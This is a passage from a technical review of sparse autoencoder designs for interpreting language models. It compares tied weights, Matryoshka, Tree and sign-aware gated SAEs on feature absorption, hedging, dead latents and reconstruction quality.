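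Tied weights no longer protect against absorption if latents compete. With k = 1, a tied TopK SAE can use the merged atom when the parent and child features occur together and the parent's atom when the parent occurs alone, which is full absorption. Matching pursuit also uses tied weights, and Chanin's result on Gemma shows that they are not enough to prevent absorption when the encoder subtracts one atom at a time.

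Tying the encoder to the decoder can remove absorption in a toy model, but it does not prevent hedging, the mixing that comes from missing latents. A tied encoder can still produce exactly the coefficients that the hedged atom requires in the earlier one-latent example. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso detected hedging in Gemma dictionaries of every width they tested.

A drawback of tied weights is more interference, because the encoder directions cannot shift away from overlapping atoms. A threshold high enough to block this interference would also hide weak features.

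### Making the parent necessary

Matryoshka SAEs change the objective but not the encoder. Suppose the parent latent is in the small inner dictionary and the child latent is only in the full one. If the parent latent is inactive when both features are present, the inner dictionary reconstructs neither feature, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. This extra error can outweigh the benefit of absorption.

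In Chanin's trials on Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but the worst reconstruction. Their inner dictionary has no latent for the child feature, which encourages hedging. Less absorption also did not clearly make individual latents more useful. In the comparison by Vafaii and colleagues, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs were nearly equal on both Gemma tests.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by assigning latents to parents and allowing a child latent to fire only if its parent fires. In absorption, the child silences the parent. In a Tree SAE, that would silence the child too and leave both features unexplained. The training loss also requires each upper part of the tree to reconstruct the activation without the levels below it.

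At an L0 of 80, a four-level Tree SAE matched or beat TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, the splitting of general features into specific ones, and how well the language model predicted text from the reconstruction. It also produced fewer false parent-child pairs.

The rule alone does not ensure that a parent and child are related. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" that also fired very weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". This weak firing was enough for a latent about politics to qualify as its child. They therefore also check whether the parent's atom points partly in the direction of the child's concept, and this pair fails that check.

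The tree introduces new ways to lose a feature. A child assigned to an inactive parent can never fire, so the training procedure moves a child to another parent once it has gone more than 10 million tokens without firing. If a parent latent fails to fire on a weak general feature, the more specific latents below it cannot fire either.

### Letting one latent take both signs

Another design uses one latent instead of two to represent a signal that can be positive or negative. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) let a latent take positive or negative values, with a range around zero in which it is inactive. If a share p of all features come in exactly opposed pairs, a dictionary of width H can shrink to H(1 − p/2).

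One experiment compared sign-aware SAEs with 16,384 latents to ordinary gated SAEs with 32,768 latents, at three sites each in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the share of latents that never fired was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the sign-aware SAEs. Their share of variance explained ranged from 0.8 percentage points lower to 2.2 points higher than that of the gated SAEs.

These savings do not show that opposed concepts are common. Raters who judged the two sides of a latent without knowing which method had produced it rarely found an opposition they could name. Some latents may therefore combine two unrelated features whose directions happen to be nearly opposite, in which case there would be fewer unused latents but a new kind of mixing.

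Changing one sign-aware latent moved the model's behaviour in both directions, but changing a pair of seemingly opposite ordinary latents did not. With 32,768 latents, the original settings sometimes caused reconstruction to collapse at one site in SmolLM3-3B. Combining smaller initial thresholds with threshold resets for silent latents prevented the collapse.
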